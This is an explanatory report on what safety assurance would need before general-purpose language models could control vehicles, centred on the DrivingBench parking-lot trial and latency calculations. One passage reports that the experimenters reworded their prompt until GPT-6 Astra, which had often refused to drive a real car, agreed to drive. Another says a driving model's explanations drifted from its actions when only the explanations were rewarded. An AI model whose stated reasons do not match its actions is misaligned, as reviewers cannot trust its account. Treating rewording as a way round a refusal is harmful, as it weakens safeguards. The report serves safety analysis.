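# Language models as controllers of physical vehicles: what safety assurance would require beyond demonstration runs

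## How a language model driving a car differs from a self-driving system

Automated driving uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle in place of a person. Many carmakers sell cars that steer and brake themselves while the owner watches the road, and Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Nearly all of these vehicles run systems that engineers designed, trained and tested specifically for driving.

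A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Current ones, called vision-language models, also accept images, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell them for uses such as coding, research and correspondence. In the context of driving, a general-purpose model is one of these models put in control of a car without first being trained to drive. In September 2026, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler connected four general-purpose models to the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla in an empty parking lot (*DrivingBench*, 2026). One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished the cone course.

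The Corolla's engineering differs from a robotaxi's in nearly every way that matters for judging safety, even though a bystander would see the two do the same thing. Assessors normally judge safety using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence they can collect depends on how the system works.

### The SAE levels

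SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale that regulators and carmakers use to describe how much of the driving a system does. At Level 0, the person does all of it. At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the person remains the driver and must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system watches the road, and the person may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system never depends on a person to take over. If it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop.

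Levels 1 to 4 apply within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic the maker designed the system for. Level 5 would have no such limits.

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes the driving software it supplies for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as "enhanced level 2". Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4.

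The SAE scale classifies driving systems by who is responsible for watching the road, not by how well they drive, so a poor Level 4 system is still Level 4. Language models have no level on this scale, because SAE assigns levels according to what a feature's maker designed it to do, and no vendor designed these models to drive. The Corolla experiment resembled Level 2 from the outside because one of the experimenters sat in the driver's seat as safety driver, keeping a foot over the brake and ready to take over when the system erred. Engineers count an intervention each time a safety driver brakes or steers because the system is failing.

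### One driving cycle of a purpose-built system

Driving consists of five jobs: sensing the surroundings, locating the car, predicting what others will do, planning a path and operating the controls. Older self-driving systems used a separate hand-written program for each job. Newer ones use a single neural network that learns several of the jobs, but they still perform all five many times a second.

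Waymo's current robotaxi has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones, with overlapping fields of view out to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). A lidar emits laser light and measures the reflections, so it measures distance directly and works in the dark. Radar works similarly with radio waves, but it performs better in rain and snow and also measures an object's speed. Only the cameras can distinguish a red light from a green one. Driving cameras typically deliver 10 to 30 frames per second, and lidars commonly complete 10 to 20 scans per second.

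A self-driving system usually locates the car by comparing sensor data with a detailed stored map and adding readings from satellites, wheel-speed sensors and motion sensors. This can give the car's position to within a few centimetres. Some makers do without the detailed map and estimate the car's position relative to the lanes its cameras detect.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines three connected networks for prediction and planning. The Sensor Fusion Encoder, designed for fast reactions, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects with positions and properties. The Driving VLM (vision-language model) interprets the whole scene from camera images and handles unusual cases. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts how other road users will move and generates trajectories for the car.

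A trajectory is a list of future positions, each with a time attached. NVIDIA's driving models, for instance, produce 64 positions a tenth of a second apart, covering 6.4 seconds. The car rarely follows a trajectory to its end, because a new one keeps replacing it.

Before Waymo's car acts on a trajectory, a separate validation layer on board verifies it. Engineers call this kind of component a run-time monitor, meaning a separate, simpler system that checks each command and can block or replace it. A controller then turns the approved trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects for error, typically 50 to 100 times a second.

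All of this runs in the car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big for a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. Most of the industry now relies on some form of this method, called distillation.

### One driving cycle of a general-purpose model

In DrivingBench, the model could interact with the car only through three tools, which are software functions that a language model calls by writing a short structured command. The experimenters mounted a comma four, an aftermarket driving computer with cameras, on the Corolla's windscreen and connected it to a laptop over a phone's wireless hotspot. The laptop ran an ordinary agent application of the sort programmers use, and the model ran on its vendor's servers.

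A cycle begins when the model calls the observe tool, which returns two still images, one narrow and one wide, along with the car's speed, its steering angle and the time left on the current command. The model then generates some hidden reasoning, followed by a call to set_motion. The call specifies a direction (left, right or straight), a steering percentage, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 metres a second, a duration between 5 and 60 seconds, and a brief reason. A controller converts the percentage into a steering-wheel angle. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, converts the angle into bounded torque on the wheel, while a separate loop holds the speed. The car brakes when the time runs out. A new command replaces the current one at once, and a third tool, stop_now, brakes the car immediately.

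One command recorded by Ramabadran and colleagues set the steering to 30 per cent right and the speed to 1.2 metres a second for 12 seconds. If nothing interrupts it, that command moves the car about 14 metres. A planner that refreshes ten times a second would produce 120 trajectories in the same time. The interface allows a model to correct itself sooner, but the model must first process a new camera frame, then generate and send a new command, which took even the fastest of the four models seconds. The car keeps moving during this latency, the time from the capture of a camera frame to the moment the car begins to act on it, so latency is part of the driving task.

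Most of the middle jobs among the five have no dedicated component in this cycle. The model has no map and no measured position, and no component tracks objects from frame to frame or measures their distance. Any locating, predicting and planning happens implicitly while the model generates text, and the model's only memory is the conversation so far. The cameras don't cover the ground beside and behind the car or the strip directly in front of the bumper.

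DrivingBench was nonetheless a harder test than most that language models had faced in driving, because it was closed-loop, meaning the model's actions changed what the cameras showed next. A wrong action put the car somewhere it should not be, and the model had to make its next decision from there. Most earlier evaluations were open-loop, such as questions about recorded footage, where a wrong answer only lowered the score.

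### Three arrangements that news reports confuse

A headline that says a language model drives a car can refer to three quite different designs.

In the oldest arrangement, the language model advises a conventional driving system. Can Cui and colleagues' Talk2Drive, tested in field experiments published in 2024, turned a passenger's spoken requests into settings for an existing driving system. Xiaoyu Tian and colleagues went further with DriveVLM, training a vision-language model to produce driving decisions and rough trajectories, which a conventional planner then refined. In both systems, as Ramabadran and colleagues summarise them, the language model's output still passes through conventional driving software before it affects the vehicle's motion.

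The second design is the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text, outputs movements, and learns from examples of the task, here driving. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve tested on public roads in 2024, is an early case. Waymo (2024) presented EMMA, a research model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini and trained on driving data to turn sensor input into trajectories.

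NVIDIA's Alpamayo is the best documented of these designs. *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists four deficiencies of general-purpose models for driving. They process images one at a time, while a car needs to combine views from several cameras over several moments. Their explanations are loose narratives, but driving requires a stated decision with a cause that the cameras could observe. They write numbers as text, which is slow and does not account for how a car can move. Finally, nothing ensures that the action matches the explanation.

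The remedy for the third deficiency is worth following in detail, since a general-purpose model at the wheel goes without it. Alpamayo has an extra component, the action expert, that produces 64 pairs of an acceleration $a$ and a path curvature $\kappa$. Simple equations of motion then turn these into speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ at each step of $\Delta T = 0.1$ seconds:

$$v^{i+1} = v^i + a^i\,\Delta T, \qquad \theta^{i+1} = \theta^i + \kappa^i v^i\,\Delta T + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa^i a^i\,\Delta T^2$$

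The action expert cannot produce a path that jumps sideways or turns on the spot, because its equations do not allow it. Cao and colleagues compared it with a model that generated its trajectory as tokens, the units in which language models write. With the action expert, 97 per cent of trajectories stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, against 44 per cent without it, and the score in a closed-loop simulator roughly doubled. Both models were the same size and learned from the same driving data, so the gap comes from the form of the output alone.

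Carmakers already sell cars with vision-language-action models to ordinary customers. The Chinese carmaker XPENG fully rolled out its second-generation model on 22 September, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had also fitted a version to cars with an older chip, the NVIDIA Orin-X. A conventional vision-language model needs several seconds for one pass on that chip. XPENG's engineers distilled a small image-processing network from a larger one, designing it to compress the output of seven cameras and use little computation on sky and empty road. They also rewrote the software around it, and the company puts the combined gain at up to fortyfold.

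The third design is the one in DrivingBench: an unmodified general-purpose model, with no driving system above or below it except the low-level actuation.

Even specialist reporting confuses language models with self-driving systems. In January 2026 Electrek reported from the CES trade show that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would ship with NVIDIA's complete driving software "including the new Alpamayo reasoning capabilities". According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page from August, the published Alpamayo models run in data centres and serve as teachers for smaller, distilled versions. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with those distilled versions around late 2026 or early 2027. The largest published model, Alpamayo 2 Super, needed about 72,000 mebibytes of memory in a seven-camera test, more than the 64 gigabytes on the in-car computer NVIDIA intends for the distilled versions.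 It is easy to make a similar mistake about Waymo, which trained its Driving VLM with the help of Gemini but does not use Gemini to drive its taxis.

### What differs for an assessor

The table compares a purpose-built system, a vision-language-action model and a general-purpose model. It is based on how Waymo, NVIDIA, and Ramabadran and colleagues describe their own systems.

| | Waymo's robotaxi | Alpamayo and its distilled students | General-purpose model in DrivingBench |
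|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company's own driving records and simulation, with added knowledge from Gemini | About 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations (Alpamayo 2 Super) | Undisclosed; probably little that is specific to driving |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar, microphones | Several cameras and a record of the car's own motion | Two forward camera views, speed, steering angle |
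| Where the computation runs | In the car | Teacher in a data centre, student in the car | On the vendor's servers, over a phone connection |
| Redundancy | Lidar and radar back up the cameras; a separate layer checks trajectories | Depends on the car around the student | None in sensing; fixed limits on commands and a person at the brake |
| Operational design domain | Set by Waymo for its service | For each carmaker to define | None from the vendor; the experimenters kept to one lot at walking to jogging pace |
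| Who can inspect or freeze the model | Waymo | Anyone who downloads it, though the training data is private | The vendor |

Redundancy means that a system keeps working when one part fails. When dirt or glare blocks a camera on a Waymo car, the car relies on lidar and radar to perceive its surroundings. Waymo also fits the sensors with cleaning systems. If the Corolla's forward view had washed out, the model would have had no other information about the cones.

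A subtler problem is that a general-purpose language model has no operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. An engineer can define and justify those conditions by knowing what a system learned from and where others have tested it. Nobody outside the vendor knows what driving material, if any, went into a general-purpose model, so there is no principled basis for defining them. Only trials would show whether the model can handle dusk, wet asphalt or a pedestrian.

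Another difference is whether the developer can keep the tested model unchanged. A carmaker can download Alpamayo's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. It can then test and ship one fixed version, and NVIDIA presents this control as essential to safety work. With a hosted general-purpose model, the vendor decides when to update or withdraw a version, and Ramabadran and colleagues warn that their results depend on the models and applications available at the time. This weakness is specific to hosted models. Some general-purpose models also have downloadable weights, and a developer could freeze one of those, but the other differences in the table would remain.

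Providers of hosted models also hide the raw reasoning and show at most a short summary, so the experimenters asked for a reason with each command. Those reasons help in reconstructing a failure, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. When Cao and colleagues rewarded Alpamayo only for good explanations, its explanation score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement between its explanations and its actual movement fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Agreement rose to 0.85 only after they added a separate reward for consistency. The reasons a general-purpose model gives for its steering commands have had no comparable check.

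### The argument from general knowledge

The main reason to put a general-purpose model in a car is to handle rare events. Purpose-built systems learn from driving, which is mostly uneventful, so even an enormous record contains few examples of any particular oddity. A language model has learned a great deal about fires, floods, parades and police officers from other sources. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle burning on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, and a system that looks only for free space would drive through, while one with broad knowledge would have a reason to turn round.

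Some people go further and expect driving to become one more ability of general-purpose AI, as translation and programming have. Within the industry, Wayve and Tesla come closest to this view. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that both companies favour one large network over several specialised ones. They appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computation and data tend to beat hand-designed structure. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the same publication that a single model of the EMMA type is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". The publication lists such a model's drawbacks as latency, accuracy and the difficulty of validating a black box. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has conceded that the field has no consensus on whether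 the system should be one component. But both sides train their models on driving, so a win for Wayve and Tesla would vindicate the large vision-language-action model without showing whether a model can drive without that training.

The strongest result in favour of general-purpose models comes from NVIDIA's benchmark of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, where the argument for such models is that they should do better. NVIDIA lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.502 and its own Alpamayo 2 Super, which was trained on 115,000 hours of driving, at 0.433. On LingoQA, an older set of questions about driving scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15 points and GPT-4o by 23, though both of those general-purpose models are much older than GPT-5.5. Both benchmarks grade answers in words, and neither tests whether a model can control a car.

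An early test of language models showed a gap between knowing the rules of the road and noticing hazards in time. In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave models both parts of the British theory test. GPT-4o scored 88 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, above the pass mark of 86, but failed hazard perception, in which the candidate watches a video and responds as a danger develops. Fewer than one in five of the hazards it flagged were real. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are out of date, but the DrivingBench course tested the same gap again with a moving car.

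There is also direct evidence that competent driving, at least in simulation, needs very little general knowledge. In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a driving model with no language component and 68 million parameters, roughly 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) reports that the model learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day on one eight-processor machine, and finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own closed-loop simulator. About seven of those hours came from that simulator's training scenes, which may have helped. But a benchmark average reveals little about how a model handles rare situations such as a burning vehicle. Someone who thinks driving requires general knowledge can accept the whole result and still argue that the knowledge is needed in those situations.

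That reply is fair, but it leaves little of the case for using a general-purpose model as the driver. If broad knowledge is useful in rare scenes and a small specialised network handles the rest, the natural design is the one Waymo describes, in which the language model contributes a signal about the fire, other components measure distances, and a separate layer checks the path. The only real-car evidence for the stronger claim, that a general-purpose model can do the whole job unaided, is one completed run by one model at very low speed. That run does show that the ability exists in some form without training in driving, which few engineers would have assumed two years earlier.

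## What the DrivingBench trial tested and what it found

DrivingBench began as a weekend idea. Its three creators met at the AI mathematics start-up Axiom Math. After watching demonstrations of new models painting and moving objects, they wondered whether one could drive a car, according to *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026). They rented a 2022 Corolla without telling the rental company their plan. Ramabadran told Gault that they wanted to find out whether plugging ChatGPT into a car was possible at all, not to show that it was practical. One good run is enough to show that it is possible, but judging safety takes far more evidence.

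### The car, the interface and the course

The comma four connects to the Corolla's CAN bus, the network that carries commands between the car's computers. Gault reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Comma in September 2026, after two crashes involving the system killed three people. For the trial, the experimenters modified the device's openpilot software so that it only carried out the model's commands, issued through the tools observe, set_motion and stop_now.

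That interface replaced several earlier ones. At first the models had to submit a path as points in metres, a line drawn on the camera image or a chain of curves, and the software rejected any path the car could not follow. The models judged absolute distances badly, and every rejection led to another round of thinking. A steering percentage worked better because `observe` returns the measured steering on the same scale, so a model can compare the steering it requested with the steering it got. The final software also reduces an excessive steering request to the car's limit instead of rejecting it. Ramabadran and colleagues made these changes without controlled comparisons, so nobody knows how much each one helped. They also reworded the task until GPT-6 Astra, which had often refused to drive a real car, agreed to do it. The trial therefore tested unmodified models on an interface and a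 prompt that the experimenters had adapted to them.

Cones marked out a lane around a U-shaped lot. It ran about 47 metres up the main aisle, 27 metres across and 18 metres down the last aisle, into a 7-by-5-metre finish zone marked with blue mini-cones. The course had one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends, all designed around the car's limited steering. It measured 127 metres along the centreline to the finish zone. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, gives the lane's width as 8 metres, more than twice that of an ordinary traffic lane.

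The trial tested four models, each running in an application for programmers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the company's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's AI company, ran in Cursor. All four ran at medium reasoning effort and received the same prompt, which gave distance covered priority over time.

Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation, and the trial stopped at the first success. After a failure, the safety driver returned the car to the same marked start position, and the experimenters used a fixed message to ask the model why the attempt might have ended and what it could do better. They then granted another attempt with a second fixed message.

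One piece of information in the prompt was badly off. It told the models that full steering at 1 metre per second would take about 60 seconds to turn the car through 90 degrees. A quarter-turn of radius $R$ at speed $v$ takes

$$t = \frac{\pi R}{2v},$$

so 60 seconds implies a turning radius of about 38 metres. The radius that the experimenters measured during the trial was about 16 metres, which gives 25 seconds. The wrong figure came from a single calibration run that started from rest. Every model received it, so it favoured none of them, but it described a car that turned less than half as tightly as the real one.

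### How the experimenters scored progress

The score for an attempt is the furthest point the car reached along the centreline, as a share of the 127 metres. If the car strays more than 4 metres from the centreline, the score stops rising until it returns. The comma four's GPS measures the car's position, with a typical error of about 0.9 metres. No single GPS reading can add more than 20 metres of progress, which prevents a car from gaining credit by cutting across to a later part of the course.

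One result depends heavily on the width of that band. Astra's first attempt swung as far as 5.4 metres from the centreline before recovering, and it scored 49 per cent. Ramabadran and colleagues calculated that a 3-metre band would have cut this to 17 per cent, or about 22 metres of the course. The car leaves a narrower band sooner and re-enters it later, if at all. If it re-entered more than 20 metres further on, the cap on each reading would have kept the score from ever catching up, which probably explains why one metre of tolerance makes such a difference.

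In a lane 8 metres wide, a car 5.4 metres from the middle is outside the cones. The experimenters estimated the centreline from the cones they could see, so the distance is approximate. Even so, the 49 per cent probably includes a stretch where Astra had left its lane and the safety driver let it continue. The ranking of the four models stays the same for any band between 4 and 6 metres.

### Results

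| Model | Application | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Longest distance driven | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49% | 100% | not needed | 134.7 m | $9.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% | 73.7 m | $3.95 |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% | 22.6 m | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% | 17.1 m | $1.05 |

On its successful run, Astra entered the finish zone 4 minutes 44 seconds after its first command and called stop_now there 21 seconds later. The official time of 5 minutes 22 seconds runs until the safety driver disengaged the system. The car averaged about 0.4 metres per second, roughly a third of walking pace, and stood still for 35 per cent of the time. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute.

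The other ten attempts ended when the safety driver braked. Across all eleven attempts the car covered about 427 metres, or one intervention every 43 metres. Astra alone had one intervention in 202 metres. The experimenters report no collisions, but several of the failed attempts ended with the car heading for a kerb or a planted island, so the lack of collisions is due as much to the safety driver as to the models.

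### Why ten attempts failed

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, and in all eight the model had misread the boundary. Both lines of cones were visible in the camera frames, but the model put the lane on the wrong side of the first diagonal line or aimed the car at the line itself. In the clearest case, Sol's second attempt, the last command was to drive straight ahead at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds. Sol's stated reason was that the car was centred between green cones on the left and red ones on the right, but the colours had no meaning. The car drove over the line of mini-cones towards an island, and Sol later identified its assumption about colour as the decisive error.

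The two remaining failures came much further on, at the right turn into the cross aisle, where Astra committed to a plan too early. In its first attempt, it treated the car as aligned with the lane, straightened the wheel and raised the requested speed to 1.5 metres per second. When the boundary came closer, it commanded full right steering at a lower speed. This was the correct response, but the car no longer had enough room to make the turn, partly because latency had used up some of the space. The car drifted onto the left-hand cones and the island beside them.

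The car's steering contributed too. A request for 100 per cent steering corresponds to a steering-wheel angle of 180 degrees, but the wheel typically reached only about 130. openpilot also cannot steer a stationary car, because its steering control becomes active only above 0.3 metres per second. The wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90 per cent of a change when the car was already rolling, and 4.0 seconds from rest. According to Sol's output during its first attempt, the measured steering was still about 1 per cent two seconds into a turn, so the car kept going almost straight.

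A model could avoid the slower case by sending each new command before the old one ran out, so the car never stopped, but the models rarely did this. Of the 32 commands that called for a large steering change, 26 arrived after the previous command had expired and the car had braked. Astra replaced a running command 4 of a possible 30 times and Sol 1 of a possible 6, while Fable and Grok never did.

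Ramabadran and colleagues sorted the failures into these groups using the recordings, the reasons the models gave for each command, and the models' later reflections. They acknowledge that one failure can have several causes. The wheel angles and the car's path are on record, but claims about what a model misperceived are less certain because they rest partly on its own stated reasons.

### Learning across attempts

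Astra and Fable improved a great deal between attempts. After its first failure, Astra proposed shorter moves at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends and islands, and every command in its second attempt stayed within that speed range. It also called observe 33 times instead of 13. The second attempt lasted about four times as long, so Astra observed less often per minute, but it observed once every 4.1 metres instead of every 5.2. Distance matters more than time here because the cones are stationary.

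Fable improved because it read the scene correctly. It began its third attempt by stating that the diagonal line should be on its left, commanded full left steering four times, and got through the first turn and the long aisle after it. At the next turn, where Astra had failed, it commanded only 30 per cent right steering, based on a frame that was 20 seconds old, and the car could not make the turn.

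The faulty figure in the prompt may have contributed to that. After its second attempt, Fable wrote that the car turned far more sharply than expected at full steering, and that it would use 30 per cent by default. With the true turning radius from the start, it would have had less reason to overcorrect. Ramabadran and colleagues do not draw this connection, and a single attempt cannot confirm it.

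Grok and Sol also described their mistakes accurately, but their driving barely changed. After its second attempt, Grok wrote that it should overlap its commands, and at the start of the third it stated that it would use short, overlapping moves. But every later command in that attempt arrived after the previous one had expired. Grok took about 18 seconds between commands, and the interface accepted durations of up to 60 seconds, so longer commands could have kept the car moving. The car would then have travelled further between observations of the road, so Grok needed a different balance between speed, duration and caution, which it never found.

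Researchers had already reported this "knowing-doing gap" in language models that play games or choose between gambles. Sol and Grok gave accurate accounts of what went wrong and then failed at the same turn. For anyone reviewing an incident, an accurate account from a model therefore offers less reassurance about the next attempt than one from a human driver.

### One failed attempt, command by command

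Sol's third attempt had only two commands. The model had just identified its mistake about the colours, and it began by writing that it would ignore them and follow the continuous line of cones as the left boundary of the lane. This reading was correct, and following it required a left turn.

The first command told the car to go straight. The safety driver then followed the trial's procedure and pressed a button on the steering wheel to release the car from standstill. The car typically started moving about 3 seconds after a command. This command ran out and the car braked while Sol was still preparing the next one.

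The second command came 14.8 seconds after the first, and it was again to go straight. Sol had asked for 1 metre per second, but the car reached 2.8. The experimenters traced this kind of overshoot to the Toyota-specific part of openpilot. While the car is stopped, that software keeps adding up the gap between the requested acceleration and the actual one, which is zero. The acceleration it orders, $a$, therefore grows at a rate of

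$$\frac{da}{dt} = 0.5\,a_{\text{req}} - 0.03 \ \text{m/s}^3,$$

where $a_{\text{req}}$ is the acceleration requested. Nothing happens until $a$ passes the level needed to get the car rolling, which was about 0.52 metres per second squared on flat ground. With a request of 0.5, for example, the build-up takes about 2.4 seconds. By the time the car moves, the stored-up order is large enough to carry it well past the speed that the model wanted.

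The car crossed the line of cones at 2.8 metres per second, heading towards a landscaped island, and the safety driver braked. The attempt lasted 27 seconds, and the car was moving for about 10 of them. It travelled 17.1 metres but earned credit for only about 8 metres of the course, which is consistent with it leaving the lane.

Two separate faults combined in this attempt. Sol chose a direction that contradicted the plan it had just written, and the car then moved in that direction at nearly three times the requested speed. Correct speed control would have given the safety driver more time, but the attempt would still have failed because a straight path leaves a bending lane at any speed. A review of only the model or only the car would have missed one of these faults.

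### What one trial per model can support

Each model had one independent trial. The attempts within it shared a conversation, so by the second and third the model had seen part of the course and thought about its errors. It is therefore unclear how much of Astra's success came from learning about driving and how much from learning about this particular lot. The website that Ramabadran and colleagues maintain also ranks the models by first attempt, in which none of them finished. Astra leads that ranking with 49 per cent, followed by the others with 9, 8 and 6 per cent. The first attempt is the better guide to how a model would do somewhere new, because a model driving on an unfamiliar street could not review its errors and start again.

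A single success is also compatible with a very low success rate, since a model with a 5 per cent chance of finishing would finish one trial in 20 on average. It also doesn't prove that the model that finished is better than the other three. If all four had the same one-in-four chance of finishing, exactly one would finish in about 42 per cent of repetitions, since $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.42$. How far apart the models were from the start is better evidence that they differ.

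Comparisons between vendors are also harder to interpret because each application adds its own hidden instructions and delay. Claude Code might account for part of Fable's slowness, and Cursor for part of Grok's. Ramabadran and colleagues therefore describe their results as comparing combinations of model and application. Astra and Sol provide the cleanest comparison because both ran in Codex with the same settings, and the gap between them was the widest of all. Something in the newer model probably accounts for the difference, although one trial each cannot establish how large the difference is.

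The course left out most of what makes driving dangerous. Nothing on it moved except the car, so the models never had to predict what a pedestrian or another driver would do. They drove slowly and could stop at any point, losing only time. The car was stationary for 73 per cent of Fable's third attempt, which was the second-best result in the trial. In traffic, a car that stops in its lane for half a minute while the model works out its next action is a hazard, so a strategy that scores well on this course could be unacceptable on a road.

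华尔街见闻 suggested that the result might erode the competitive advantage that companies such as Tesla get from their driving data. That would require a general-purpose model to match trained systems in traffic and at road speeds, and DrivingBench tested neither condition.

### Press accounts and later projects

Several reports got the trial wrong in ways that affect how safe it appears. AutoSpies' *Researchers Find that AI Models Struggle* (2026) links to an article in the car magazine The Drive whose web address includes the claim that Grok "crashed immediately". On Grok's first attempt, the car did go straight into a gate of mini-cones, but the safety driver braked before it reached the island behind them. The experimenters stated that no collisions occurred, but they evidently didn't count cars running into or over lines of mini-cones, which happened more than once. Their own materials may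 have added to the confusion. After each failed attempt, the model received a message that the attempt had probably ended because of "a mistake or collision", and the website's scoring rules explain how a collision affects the score.

Other errors concern distance. Gault writes that Grok, Sol and Fable drove only a few metres, but Fable drove 73.7 metres on its third attempt, and even Sol drove at least 15 metres on every attempt. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo*, gives the course length as 134.7 metres, which is actually the distance Astra drove, including the last stretch inside the finish zone.

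Some reports in China said that a language model had passed "subject two", the closed-course part of the country's driving test. 凤凰网's *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026) corrected them, pointing out that the experimenters did not follow any country's licensing standard. An examiner would also have stopped the test at the first intervention, and Astra finished only after an intervention.

People speak loosely of connecting a car to a chatbot. *Man Hooks Up His 1994 Jeep Cherokee to ChatGPT* (Perez, 2026) describes a December 2026 project in which the owner tapped 44 wires so that ChatGPT or Claude could work the windows, mirrors, lights and ignition. The account mentions no control over steering or brakes, so it adds nothing to the evidence on driving. The follow-up that Ramabadran and colleagues plan would be more useful, with several independent trials per model, different levels of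 reasoning effort, and longer and harder courses.

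## Working out the speed that the model's delay allows

GPT-6 Astra averaged about 0.4 metres per second on its successful run, and latency is one reason it could not have gone much faster. A model that responds slowly is safe only at speeds where the car travels a short distance before the model's next command takes effect. The highest safe speed can be calculated from the delay, the braking rate and the clear distance ahead.

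### Where the seconds go

With a hosted model, the delay has six parts. The camera captures a frame, and the phone connection uploads it to the vendor's servers. The model reads the image and the conversation so far (prefill), then generates its reasoning and answer one token at a time (decoding). The tool call travels back to the car, and the steering or brakes respond.

Ramabadran and colleagues did not time these parts separately, but *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate times for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model. On a workstation graphics processor (GPU), processing the images took 87 milliseconds, prefill 165, decoding 272 and producing the trajectory 193, for a total of 717. Decoding took the longest even though the model's reasoning averages only about 16 tokens. General-purpose models usually generate much longer reasoning, so decoding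 probably accounts for most of their delay.

In DrivingBench, the median time from the previous tool call to a motion command was 4.9 seconds for Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. The full delay is longer because these times leave out the car's response, which took seconds for a steering change. If the previous call was itself a motion command, the model's newest frame was also older than the measured time.

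Astra's car typically travelled about 4 metres between the capture of the latest frame and the acceptance of the next command. In the worst cases, the delay was much longer. Grok sent the last command of its second attempt 17 seconds after its last frame, by which time the car had rolled 7.4 metres. Fable once acted on a frame 55 seconds old, but the car was almost stationary and had moved only 2.1 metres.

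An interface can also hide the delay. In a development run with an earlier path-based interface, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model planned. The software then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. In the final version, every tool response carries a timestamp and `observe` returns the age of the image, so the model can at least allow for the delay.

Published delays often cover only inference, the time the model spends computing. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured the whole delay on a full-sized test vehicle. One driving model, DriveVA, needed 1.03 seconds for inference but 1.50 seconds from camera to finished plan, because the computer also had to convert frames, wait for the next one and pass on the result. The car followed each plan until the next one arrived, so the plan in use was typically based on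 an image 2.26 seconds old.

### From delay to speed

A car travelling at speed $v$ that starts to brake after a delay $t$, with deceleration $a$, stops in a distance

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the braking distance is about 14 metres, whatever is driving. A delay of 4.9 seconds adds 68 metres, for a total of about 82 metres. With a delay of half a second, the total is about 21 metres.

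The same equation gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a clear distance $D$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD} - at.$$

The table applies both formulas to DrivingBench's median delays, with two shorter delays for comparison.

| Delay | Example | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed with 40 m of clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Fast on-board system | 15 m | 82.7 km/h |
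| 0.5 s | Slower on-board system | 21 m | 73.5 km/h |
| 4.9 s | GPT-6 Astra | 82 m | 26.5 km/h |
| 5.4 s | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 m | 24.5 km/h |
| 12.5 s | Grok 4.6 | 187 m | 11.3 km/h |
| 22.2 s | Claude Fable 5.1 | 322 m | 6.4 km/h |

When the delay is long, braking has little effect on the highest speed, which is close to $D/t$, so halving the delay nearly doubles it. Shortening an already short delay helps much less because braking then limits the speed. Here, cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds adds only 9 km/h, and even a system with no delay could not exceed 85 km/h.

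Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, rearrange the equation to give a time budget, which is often the more useful form for an assessor:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

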